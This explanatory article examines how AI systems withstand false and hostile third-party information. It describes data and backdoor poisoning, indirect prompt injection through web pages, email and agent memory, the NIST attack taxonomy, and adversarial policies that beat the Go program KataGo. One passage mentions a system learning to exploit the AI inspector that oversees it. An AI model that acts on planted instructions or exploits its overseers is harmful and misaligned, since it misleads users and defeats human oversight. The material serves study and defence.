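# Resistance of AI systems to false and hostile third-party information, in training and in use

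## What third-party information is and where it enters an AI system

Third-party information is material that reaches an AI system from anyone other than its developer, its operator or the user it is serving. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it, such as a pharmacy's chat assistant, and the user types the questions. Everyone else is a third party, including the author of a web page, a contractor who scores the model's answers and a stranger whose email the assistant opens. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from third-party text and take in more of it whenever they search the web. Some of that text is wrong, and people have planted some of it on purpose. A system that keeps behaving correctly anyway is robust. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference on AI safety,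 applies the word both to unfamiliar inputs and to "adversarial" ones, which somebody designed to make the system fail.

Whether information is third-party depends on who wrote it, regardless of who delivers it. A stranger's email is still third-party information when a user pastes it into the chat. Ratings are less clear-cut, because the developer hires the raters and sets their questions. But the raters make their own judgements, and the developer can hardly recheck them all, so it makes sense to count ratings too. Even a user's thumbs-up counts once the developer trains on it, because it then affects answers to other people, to whom that user is a stranger.

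Jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output, fall outside the subject. So do cases in which an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or email) oversteps its task with no outside prompting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies made a similar distinction in October 2026, in guidance on agents that take "uninstructed" actions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance counts any action as instructed if the agent takes it because of planted instructions or a deliberately tampered model.

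### Errant and malicious information

Suppose a drug should be taken once a week, but a web page says once a day. A patient who follows the page takes seven times the proper dose. The same text can be errant or malicious information, depending on the intent behind it. If the writer misread a leaflet, the page is errant information, which is wrong or misleading but not intended to harm. If the writer posted it so that chatbots would repeat it, the page is malicious information, which is made or placed to change what an AI system believes or does.

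"Malicious" describes an aim towards the system, and that aim need not be immoral. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard taxonomy of attacks on AI, mentions free tools that artists can use to protect their copyright by making their pictures harmful as training data. Those pictures are malicious information under the definition above, even if the artists are justified.

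The distinction matters because the two kinds of error have different statistics. Suppose that 2% of the pages about the drug have the wrong schedule, that the errors are independent, and that the assistant reads five pages and goes with the majority. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about one in 13,000, though the true figure would be higher because writers copy one another's mistakes. An attacker also needs three of the five pages to be wrong, but their chance of success doesn't depend on the 2% rate. They write three pages, check whether the assistant's answer has changed, and rewrite the pages if it hasn't.

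Attackers can also adapt to a defence once it is in place. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often appear very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. Most defences are supported only by experiments, not proof. Detecting attacks and discarding them does not avoid the problem, because detecting inputs built to fool a classifier is equivalent to classifying them robustly, according to a result by Tramèr that Vassilev and colleagues cite. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

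Ong and Gupta (2018) pointed out in *AIR5* that training data come from outside sources, such as product reviews, through which both deliberate and accidental errors can enter. The security literature has concentrated on deliberate corruption, and Vassilev and colleagues put plain inaccuracy outside the scope of their taxonomy. A system could withstand every attack they list and still repeat a source's honest mistake about a drug. In their 2025 essay *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer use "integrity" more broadly, to cover the accuracy and completeness of data from the moment of collection as well as protection against tampering.

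### Entry points during training

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Information that enters during training therefore affects every user and stays until further training removes it or the developer replaces the model.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues quote an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is more than anyone could read. Song and colleagues note that common pretraining datasets have contained abusive and even illegal material, and that the number of languages on the web makes filtering harder. Anyone who can publish online can put text where it may be collected for pretraining. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a listed domain can also change its content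 after the list is published. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In the drug example, if enough copies of the once-a-day page reach the training set, the model will give that schedule from memory, and the user will have no page to inspect.

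Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and then, most commonly, on ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Hired raters, data vendors and sometimes ordinary users can all introduce information at this stage. A rater who has never heard of the drug may well prefer a fluent answer that gives a figure seven times too high to a correct but dull one. A single such vote has little effect, but if many raters make the same error, the second model learns to score such answers highly and training pushes the assistant towards them. Developers also buy examples or generate them with another model, whose mistakes about the drug can enter the training data along with its good answers. Like pretraining data, all of this shapes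 the assistant's weights.

Many organisations skip most of this work and download a finished model. Its publisher has had complete control over the weights, and the downloader cannot audit them the way programmers audit open-source code. A downloaded medical model could already contain the wrong schedule. Further training on the organisation's own data may not fix this. Vassilev and colleagues report attacks in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Software libraries and plugins also come from third parties. As long as a component stays installed, its developer can change what the system does, for instance by corrupting a dose calculator.

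### Entry points during use

A deployed model works from its context, which is everything it reads while producing an answer: the operator's instructions, the conversation, retrieved pages, tool results and stored notes. All of it arrives as one stream of text, with no separate channels for data and instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this design. It makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in third-party content as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to give one.

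Retrieval fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the context. Any site owner can write to the web, and anyone with permission to add a file can write to a company's database, which may include its customers. The effect lasts for one task. If a search brings up the once-a-day page, this user gets the wrong schedule, and the next user gets it only if the page comes up again. (The consequences may last longer, since the first user may have taken the tablets.)

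Tool results are similar. The operator chooses the tool, such as an inbox or a stock database, but strangers often supply its contents. Anyone who knows an email address can write to that inbox. An agent that finds the wrong schedule in a message could enter seven reminders a week in the patient's calendar, and they would stay there after the task ended and the message left the context.

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. The agent writes them from whatever is in its context, so anyone whose text reaches the context can indirectly influence the notes. For example, if the agent reads the bad page, it might store "takes the drug daily". Even if the site's owner corrects the page the next morning, the note will still come up in later conversations until someone deletes it. Because the note doesn't record its source, it also looks like something the user once mentioned.

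The last and newest entry point is a message from another agent. Agents increasingly pass work to one another, and Song and colleagues list delegation to other agents among the things an AI agent does. Whoever runs the sending agent can write to the receiving agent, and so, indirectly, can anyone whose text the sending agent has read. A clinic's agent might send "once daily" to a pharmacy's agent, which receives the instruction but not the page it came from. The message affects only that task unless the receiving agent stores it.

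These routes are connected, because the same false page can enter the pretraining data, mislead a rater who looks up the drug, appear in search results and be saved as a note. An assistant that checked its trained-in answer against the web would then find the same wrong answer there. Schneier and Ottenheimer make the more general claim that each level of an AI system compounds the integrity problems of the levels before it.

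### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

Calling a system robust means little without specifying which attackers it can resist. A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and Vassilev and colleagues provide the usual terms for each.

An attacker who wants the assistant to give out the wrong dose is seeking an integrity violation, which means output that serves the attacker's purpose instead of the system's. An attacker who wants to stop the assistant from answering at all is seeking an availability breakdown, and one who wants the patient's prescription list is seeking a privacy compromise. The taxonomy also includes misuse enablement, a goal that mostly concerns users who want to get around a developer's restrictions.

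Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most put questions to the system. Someone who writes a web page aimed at a commercial chatbot is normally a black-box attacker. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case, including an adversary who knows exactly which defences are in place. White-box attacks can also threaten closed models, because anyone can develop an attack on a downloaded open-weight model, and some of these attacks also work on closed ones.

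An attacker's access determines which entry points they can use. Someone who can write to the pretraining text, the ratings or the fine-tuning examples has training data control, and the attack is data poisoning. It is targeted poisoning if the model goes wrong only on questions about our drug, and backdoor poisoning if it goes wrong only when a trigger phrase is present. Publishing a doctored model requires model control and is called model poisoning. Resource control is the ability to change documents, pages or other material that the model will read in use. It permits *indirect* prompt injection, which the taxonomy distinguishes from the direct kind that users type themselves. Only the indirect kind involves third-party information. Resource control also permits knowledge base poisoning, in which a planted document steers the answers to particular questions.

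The scheme has gaps. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products and had a rival framework to offer, contains the complaint that NIST's taxonomy and the other well-known lists each cover only part of the field. On agents the complaint has some force, since the attack index of the 2025 edition has no separate entry for stored memory or for messages between agents. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 that concentrates on agents and gives them an index of their own. It is open for comment until 18 December, so some of the standard names may still change. (Readers who look it up will find "SI", for super intelligence, where they expect "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the new official vocabulary to an executive order.)

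### Average performance, worst-case performance and attack success rate

The score $s(x)$ is 1 when the system handles an input $x$ correctly and 0 when it does not. Average performance is the mean of $s(x)$ over ordinary inputs. Worst-case performance is the minimum of $s(x)$ over the inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to produce. An assistant that answers 9,990 of 10,000 ordinary dose questions correctly has an average performance of 99.9%. If an attacker can produce any of the ten questions it gets wrong, its worst-case performance is zero.

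Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour less frequent without eliminating it therefore improves the model's average behaviour but not its worst case.

Because a strict minimum is so demanding and no one can try every input, experimenters usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which hostile material produces the effect its author wanted. If an attacker tries 200 versions of the once-a-day page and the assistant repeats the wrong schedule for 30 of them, the rate is 15%. A small rate can still leave a system vulnerable, because attackers can try many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, that chance is about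 63%.

The rate also depends on the attacker. A fixed collection of old attacks will tend to give a lower rate than a person who studies the defence and works around it, so a measured rate is better read as a floor on what an attacker could achieve. Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results routinely can't be compared because they lack shared assumptions and methods, and they ask the inventors of a defence to try seriously to break it themselves. They also want robustness and accuracy measured together, because improving one often reduces the other. For example, an assistant that ignored every web page would have an attack success rate of zero on planted pages, but it would also miss the manufacturer's notice correcting the dose.

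## The argument that human-level AI needs this resistance

A pharmacist relies on letters from clinics, notices from manufacturers and notes from colleagues, and can personally check very little of it. An AI system that took over the whole job would rely on the same material. This is the starting point of an argument that AI cannot be human-level, in the sense of doing people's work about as well as they do, unless it can resist errant and malicious information. The argument combines claims that different researchers have defended separately:

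1. Most human knowledge and work depends on what other people say or write.
2. The open world contains people who are mistaken and people who deceive on purpose.
3. Deceivers multiply as a system gains money and authority, because misleading it becomes more profitable.
4. Later stages of training and use do not reliably repair a fault that enters at an earlier one.
5. Therefore a system that its developers must shelter from outside information cannot do the whole of a human job.

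The first two premises need little defence. On the third, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from a non-profit research institute, predicts that attackers will have more to gain once companies deploy AI widely. FAR.AI also expects defenders to have more to lose and to spend far more on protection. So the third premise supports an increase in attacks, but not necessarily in successful ones.

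The fourth premise is that later stages cannot be relied on to repair a fault. The backdoors that survived further training support it. Later stages do sometimes repair faults, for instance when an assistant that learned the wrong dose in training looks up the right one.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing outside the system, such as a human checker, can supply the resistance it lacks.

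### How the risk grows with exposure

Suppose the AI pharmacist reads eight outside documents a day, or 2,000 in a working year of 250 days. If each document independently has probability $p$ of misleading it, the chance that at least one of $n$ documents does so is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for repeated attack attempts.

With $p=0.1\%$ and $n=2{,}000$, the chance is about 86%. A system that handles 99.9% of documents correctly will therefore probably act on a falsehood within the year, and will do so twice on average. Keeping the chance below 1% requires a $p$ of about 0.0005%, or one document in 200,000.

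$p$ combines how often the documents are wrong with how often the system accepts a wrong one. If 2% of the documents contain a dangerous error, a system with a $p$ of 0.1% catches 95% of those errors. To reach a $p$ of 0.0005%, it could miss only one in 4,000 of them.

The 86% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the 2,000 documents are really 100 sets of 20 copies, and the system falls for either all the copies in a set or none, the chance of any failure drops to about 10%, although each failure now involves twenty documents. The 0.0005% target depends less on independence, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed $np$ however the errors are related, and $np$ is 1% at that value of $p$.

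The calculation also doesn't hold when an attacker picks the document, because $p$ is an average over ordinary documents. Suppose the system meets the 0.0005% target on 1,999 documents, and the remaining one is a forged clinic letter that an attacker has refined until it works 30% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is then about 31%. Making the system perfect on the other 1,999 documents would only reduce this to 30%.

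The formula also counts all failures equally, though a wrong opening time matters much less than a wrong dose. FAR.AI uses a looser standard and considers robustness solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, it would be acceptable if attackers could permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

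Experiments on the board game Go show how far average and worst-case performance can diverge. Here the hostile outsider's inputs are moves rather than documents. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches possible continuations before it moves.

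Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it played far better than any person and Go is already a contest against an opponent. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output to predict its replies, but it had no access to the weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

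The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a very different adversary, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More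 search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 72% of 50 games at ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but it wins by exploiting one serious error in KataGo's play.

With no extra training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

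### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's training games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, it started winning again with a variation on the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of Wu's repair and two repairs of their own. The table gives the main results from both teams. More search steps make KataGo stronger.

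| Program attacked | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, Wu's repair | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, Wu's repair | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, Wu's repair | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, Wu's repair | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
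| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different type of network | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 and May 2024 networks had received more than twice as much of Wu's corrective training as the May 2023 network, but they still lost most games to retrained adversaries. The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, induces KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stops KataGo from recapturing.

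In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat every earlier adversary, but not the last one. It also lost to a separately trained adversary that used less than 5% of the defended program's computing, though only when KataGo searched lightly. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of game records from the project, lists another adversary whose win rate fell from 91.5% at 512 search steps to 5% at 4,096. Repeated training therefore protected KataGo against attacks that took little computing to train, provided it also searched deeply.

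The third repair tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo's type of network, which evaluates positions by combining small local patterns, learns a rule for the safety of stones that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a network that isn't restricted to building up from local patterns, and it was still vulnerable to the same attack. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never meet a strategy that no good player would try.

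A robust Go program may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training on enough different attacks might work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

The newer evidence is weaker. The KataGo project released a large new network in April 2026, after Tseng and colleagues had tested their attacks on earlier versions. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotically, like an idiot, even after giving the program nine handicap stones. His claim, reported in the Chinese news article *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), fits the earlier results, but it isn't a controlled test.

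*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes similar brittleness in programs that learned small card games and other simple games by self-play. Removing some of their available moves did far more damage when an adversary chose the moves than when they were chosen at random, and longer training did not help. The parallel is loose, since KataGo's attackers could not take away its moves.

### Whether resistance is necessary for capability or comes with it

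One objection to the necessity argument is that AI has become very capable without this resistance. KataGo became superhuman with a flaw that a novice can learn to avoid, and its ordinary play is still much stronger than human play. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Language-model agents are also in use, although they still receive data and instructions in a single stream of text.

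The objection is right about skill, but KataGo's years of success against ordinary opponents were poor evidence of resistance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses until their team trained a program to look for them. Most people who play KataGo want a good game or a useful analysis, whereas an AI system that controls payments will attract people with a financial reason to search for a similar weakness.

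A second objection is that resistance will come with general capability. FAR.AI reported in 2023 that AI safety researchers had often assumed this, and some evidence supports it. Pretraining makes image classifiers more robust, and some of KataGo's failures, such as its trouble with positions that need careful counting, look like incompetence. Current systems may provide only a "facsimile of intelligence", in FAR.AI's phrase, and the weaknesses may disappear in systems that really understand their subject. FAR.AI found this plausible at first sight but was deeply uncertain about it.

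As evidence against this argument, FAR.AI cited findings from image recognition that robustness reduces accuracy. In 2022 a leading robust classifier reached 84% on ordinary images, which non-robust models had reached four years earlier. If that trade-off were fundamental, the most capable system at any time might be one of the more vulnerable ones. However, these are old results on a different kind of AI, and the trade-off doesn't explain why the Go program KataGo failed to resist attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that a perfect Go player would be good against every opponent, so playing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict in Go.

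The argument depends mainly on how quickly robustness improves compared with capability. FAR.AI proposed measuring both as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen even though each new model is harder to fool than the last.

In March 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI on which a large part of the world economy depends), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. The 45% rests partly on money and on AI systems that could speed up the research. Cryptography also offers a precedent, since attackers broke one cipher after another for decades until designers produced ones that have so far held. The 35% reflects the possibility that every advance in machine learning helps attackers as much as defenders. The failed repairs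 of 2024 make an early solution less likely, though perhaps not by much, since FAR.AI already knew about the original attack when it made the estimates.

### Sheltered inputs, fooled people and outside safeguards

Developers could try to avoid the problem by giving a system only vetted inputs. FAR.AI suggests a version of this until robust systems exist, in which developers train a system on a network cut off from the internet or give only approved users access to it. It concedes that isolation would be awkward for a system that has to learn by interacting with the world.

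Vetting suits narrow work, such as calculating doses from a fixed reference book. For the AI pharmacist, somebody would have to check 2,000 documents a year. At five minutes each, that would take about 167 hours, and a person would still be doing the part of the job that requires judgement about sources. Restricting the kind of input a system accepts doesn't necessarily make it safe, either. KataGo accepts only legal moves from its opponent, and adversarial opponents still beat it.

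Another objection is that people do human jobs even though they fall for frauds and false rumours. FAR.AI mentions cult members who lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Human-level AI therefore can't need perfect resistance. The objection is correct, and it lowers the standard in the argument from perfection to the level of resistance people have.

Matching human resistance may still be hard. Someone who loses to the ring trick can be told about it once and avoid it in the next game, whereas KataGo needed large numbers of practice games and still lost to variations. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program. Most deployed models are also fixed, so a trick that works once will work again, including on every copy of the model, while a fraudster who fools one pharmacist has to start again with the next. But people may have comparable blind spots that nobody has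 found. FAR.AI notes that experiments on people are expensive and that researchers can't query a human brain as they can a network.

The last objection is that institutions can make up for a system's lack of resistance. Pharmacies have second checks, audits and insurance because pharmacists make mistakes, and they could use similar protections with an AI system. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) argues that companies can make closed models meaningfully secure with several layers of safeguards, since one layer may catch an attack that another misses. Its evidence concerns users who try to get forbidden output, but the same reasoning applies to third-party information.

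The layers help less if they fail together. If two checkers each miss 10% of forged letters, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same letters. Checkers built from similar models could well share a weakness, as the Go programs did. This is also FAR.AI's main worry about AI safety methods that use one AI system to train or inspect another. The system under inspection may learn to exploit its inspector, particularly if its training rewards it for the inspector's approval.

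Still, this objection seriously weakens the argument's conclusion. A human pharmacist doesn't work alone, so it would be unfair to demand that an AI pharmacist resist every forged letter without help. The fair comparison is between a pharmacy that employs a person and one that uses the AI, each with safeguards suited to its weaknesses. The AI needs to be resistant enough that affordable safeguards can catch the forgeries it misses.

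### Building, deploying and calling a system human-level

FAR.AI's odds are incompatible with the claim that nobody could build human-level AI without this resistance, because they imply an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives before anyone has solved robustness. KataGo is also a counterexample in Go. A weaker claim, that such a system must tolerate some false information, is more plausible. Language models learn from a web full of mistakes, so a model that a few false sentences could derail would never have become useful. But developers can get that much tolerance without making a model resistant to an attacker.

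Saying that human-level AI needs this resistance can also mean that nobody could safely deploy the system without it. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, held a moderate form of this view. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* quotes his warning that developers won't be able to deploy models "as widely as we'd like" if making them misbehave is trivial. On this view, weak resistance limits where a system can work and how much authority it can have, without ruling it out everywhere. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk uses, requiring resilience against adversarial attack. The Edinburgh article calls this an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" is taken literally. Regulators who wanted any such systems in use would have to settle for a degree of resilience, and the exposure calculation suggests that the degree should depend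 on how many documents the system reads, who can write them and how much harm a failure would cause.

Finally, it can be a claim about what "human-level" means. Tseng and colleagues offer a usable test for Go programs, calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. None of the programs they attacked passed, although KataGo beats every human in an even game. Whether KataGo is above or below human level therefore depends on whether the term covers only average play or also the worst case. If the AI pharmacist outscored every human pharmacist on ordinary prescriptions but accepted forged letters that any of them would question, it would be superhuman on average performance but not yet human-level if the worst case counts. A pharmacy that wanted to leave it in charge would have to care about the worst case.

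## How people resist false and hostile information, and how well

A human pharmacist would question some forged letters and accept others. The pharmacist would be using what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge whether a speaker and a message deserve belief. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this.

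Sperber and colleagues base their argument on the motives of speakers and listeners. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so it might make sense to believe everyone if honest mistakes were the only danger. But listeners want the truth, while speakers want to influence them, and a falsehood sometimes does that better. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners judge whom to trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. This is an inference about evolution, and they admit that several of their assumptions are rather speculative.

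People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We don't expect strangers to bump into us, but we keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody lurches.

### Judging the source

A reliable source must be competent, meaning it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information with this particular audience. Both can vary with the topic and the situation. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, a woman gives good advice about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. A pharmacist who reads that a weekly drug should be taken daily could ask whether the writer is in a position to know the dose and whether the writer earns money on each tablet.

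Working this out for every message takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently form such impressions almost at once, though the impressions may be inaccurate.

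A person's reputation can be better evidence of honesty than their face, because someone who deals with the same people for years loses more by lying to them than a passing stranger does. But most people who repeat a reputation have never tested it, so a source can be widely trusted mainly because people have heard that others trust it.

### Judging the content

The second check is on the content of the message. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some related beliefs and work out what would follow if the sentence were true. Sperber and colleagues propose that this also tests the sentence with little extra effort, because the listener tends to notice any contradiction with those beliefs. The test is imperfect, since it covers only the few beliefs the listener recalled.

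How a listener responds to a contradiction depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses it. If a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener corrects their guess. It is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. A pharmacist who is sure that a drug should be taken weekly, but trusts the clinic that wrote "daily", has to lower their confidence in either their belief or the clinic. This usually takes deliberate thought and, in practice, probably a phone call.

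A patient who has never heard of the drug has no belief that "daily" would contradict. For this reason, Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, says the content check requires prior knowledge. The listener must know something that a wrong answer would contradict, but doesn't need to know the answer already.

Speakers who expect doubt can offer reasons, and a listener who finds the argument good can then accept the conclusion without trusting the speaker. Sperber and colleagues think that human reasoning exists largely for this purpose. On their account, people look for reasons that support their own side because they are trying to persuade, and they are more careful with other people's arguments. This works well when the members of a group disagree but want the right answer, but if they already agree, nobody offers criticism and their views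 can harden.

### How children learn whom to believe

Children show some vigilance against false information from an early age. According to research that Sperber and colleagues review, they notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they think are false.

Choosing between two speakers is harder. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed three- and four-year-olds films in which two women named four familiar objects. One woman might call a brush a brush while the other called it a plate. Across two experiments, the researchers varied how often each woman was correct. The women then gave conflicting made-up names to objects the children didn't know, such as a toilet flapper, and the experimenter asked the children which name was right.

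| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Trusted the more accurate woman | Trusted the more accurate woman |
| 100% and 25% | Trusted the more accurate woman | Trusted the more accurate woman |
| 75% and 0% | No reliable preference | Trusted the more accurate woman |
| 75% and 25% | No reliable preference | Trusted the more accurate woman |

The mixed records let the researchers distinguish between strategies. A child who simply avoids anyone who has made a mistake can't choose between a woman who was right 75% of the time and one who was never right, because both have made mistakes. The three-year-olds fitted this pattern. The four-year-olds seemed to compare how often each woman was wrong. The first experiment tested only 41 children, all from one child-care centre in Buffalo, New York, but two reviews support the general finding. *The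 role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six and found medium-to-large preferences for the more knowledgeable speaker. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning and found selectivity even in the youngest samples.

The age at which children can make finer comparisons is less certain. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies with 374 children, using speakers who differed in their degree of error. Four-year-olds identified the more accurate speaker 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, while seven-year-olds did so 88% of the time. But the seven-year-olds accepted that speaker's answer only 59% of the time, so they often knew who was more reliable without acting on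 it.

Children also have to weigh accuracy against superficial signs. In the pooled studies, three-year-olds did not reliably choose a knowledgeable but unpleasant speaker over a pleasant one who knew less, whereas children from four upwards did. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, gave 96 four- and five-year-olds a choice between a confident speaker who had been wrong and a hesitant one who had been right. Preference for the hesitant speaker increased with age. Even three-year-olds can make some fairly sophisticated judgements about competence. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which three-year-olds went to a good toy-namer for a name and to a good toy-fixer for a repair.

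Young children find deception harder to deal with than error. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker to a mean one, but children didn't understand until four that what a known liar told them was false. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible’s travel*, describe a game by Couillard and Woodward in which a sticker lay under one of two bowls and an adult always pointed to the other. The experimenters had told the children that the adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they lost. The children saw where the sticker was at the end of each round, but after ten rounds the youngest still hadn't learned to choose the bowl the adult didn't point to. Mascaro and Morin argue that three-year-olds have most of the mental abilities they need but don't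 use them, because they expect people to be truthful. They may have had little reason to expect otherwise, since most of what they hear comes from adults who look after them.

### Whether people are gullible

Adults plainly can reject what they hear. The dispute is over what they do before they have a reason to doubt.

Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people believe first and check afterwards. In one of their experiments, as described by Sperber and colleagues, participants thought they were learning Hopi words. They read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and the experimenters sometimes distracted them during the signal. If people first accept every sentence as true and then correct the false ones, distraction should prevent the correction. Participants did tend to remember false sentences as true if they had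 been distracted during the signal.

Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to spend effort on learning that a Monishna is *not* a star, because nothing followed from it for them. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Kubsch also cites reading experiments in which people slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. Gilbert's result therefore seems to hold only for claims that people neither know nor care about, which limits the theory, although many of the claims people scroll past are of this kind.

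The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before. They treat familiarity as evidence, which is reasonable if the repetitions come from independent sources but a mistake if they all come from one. The effect doesn't show that people believe whatever they hear once, but it does mean that a propagandist can make a claim more believable simply by repeating it.

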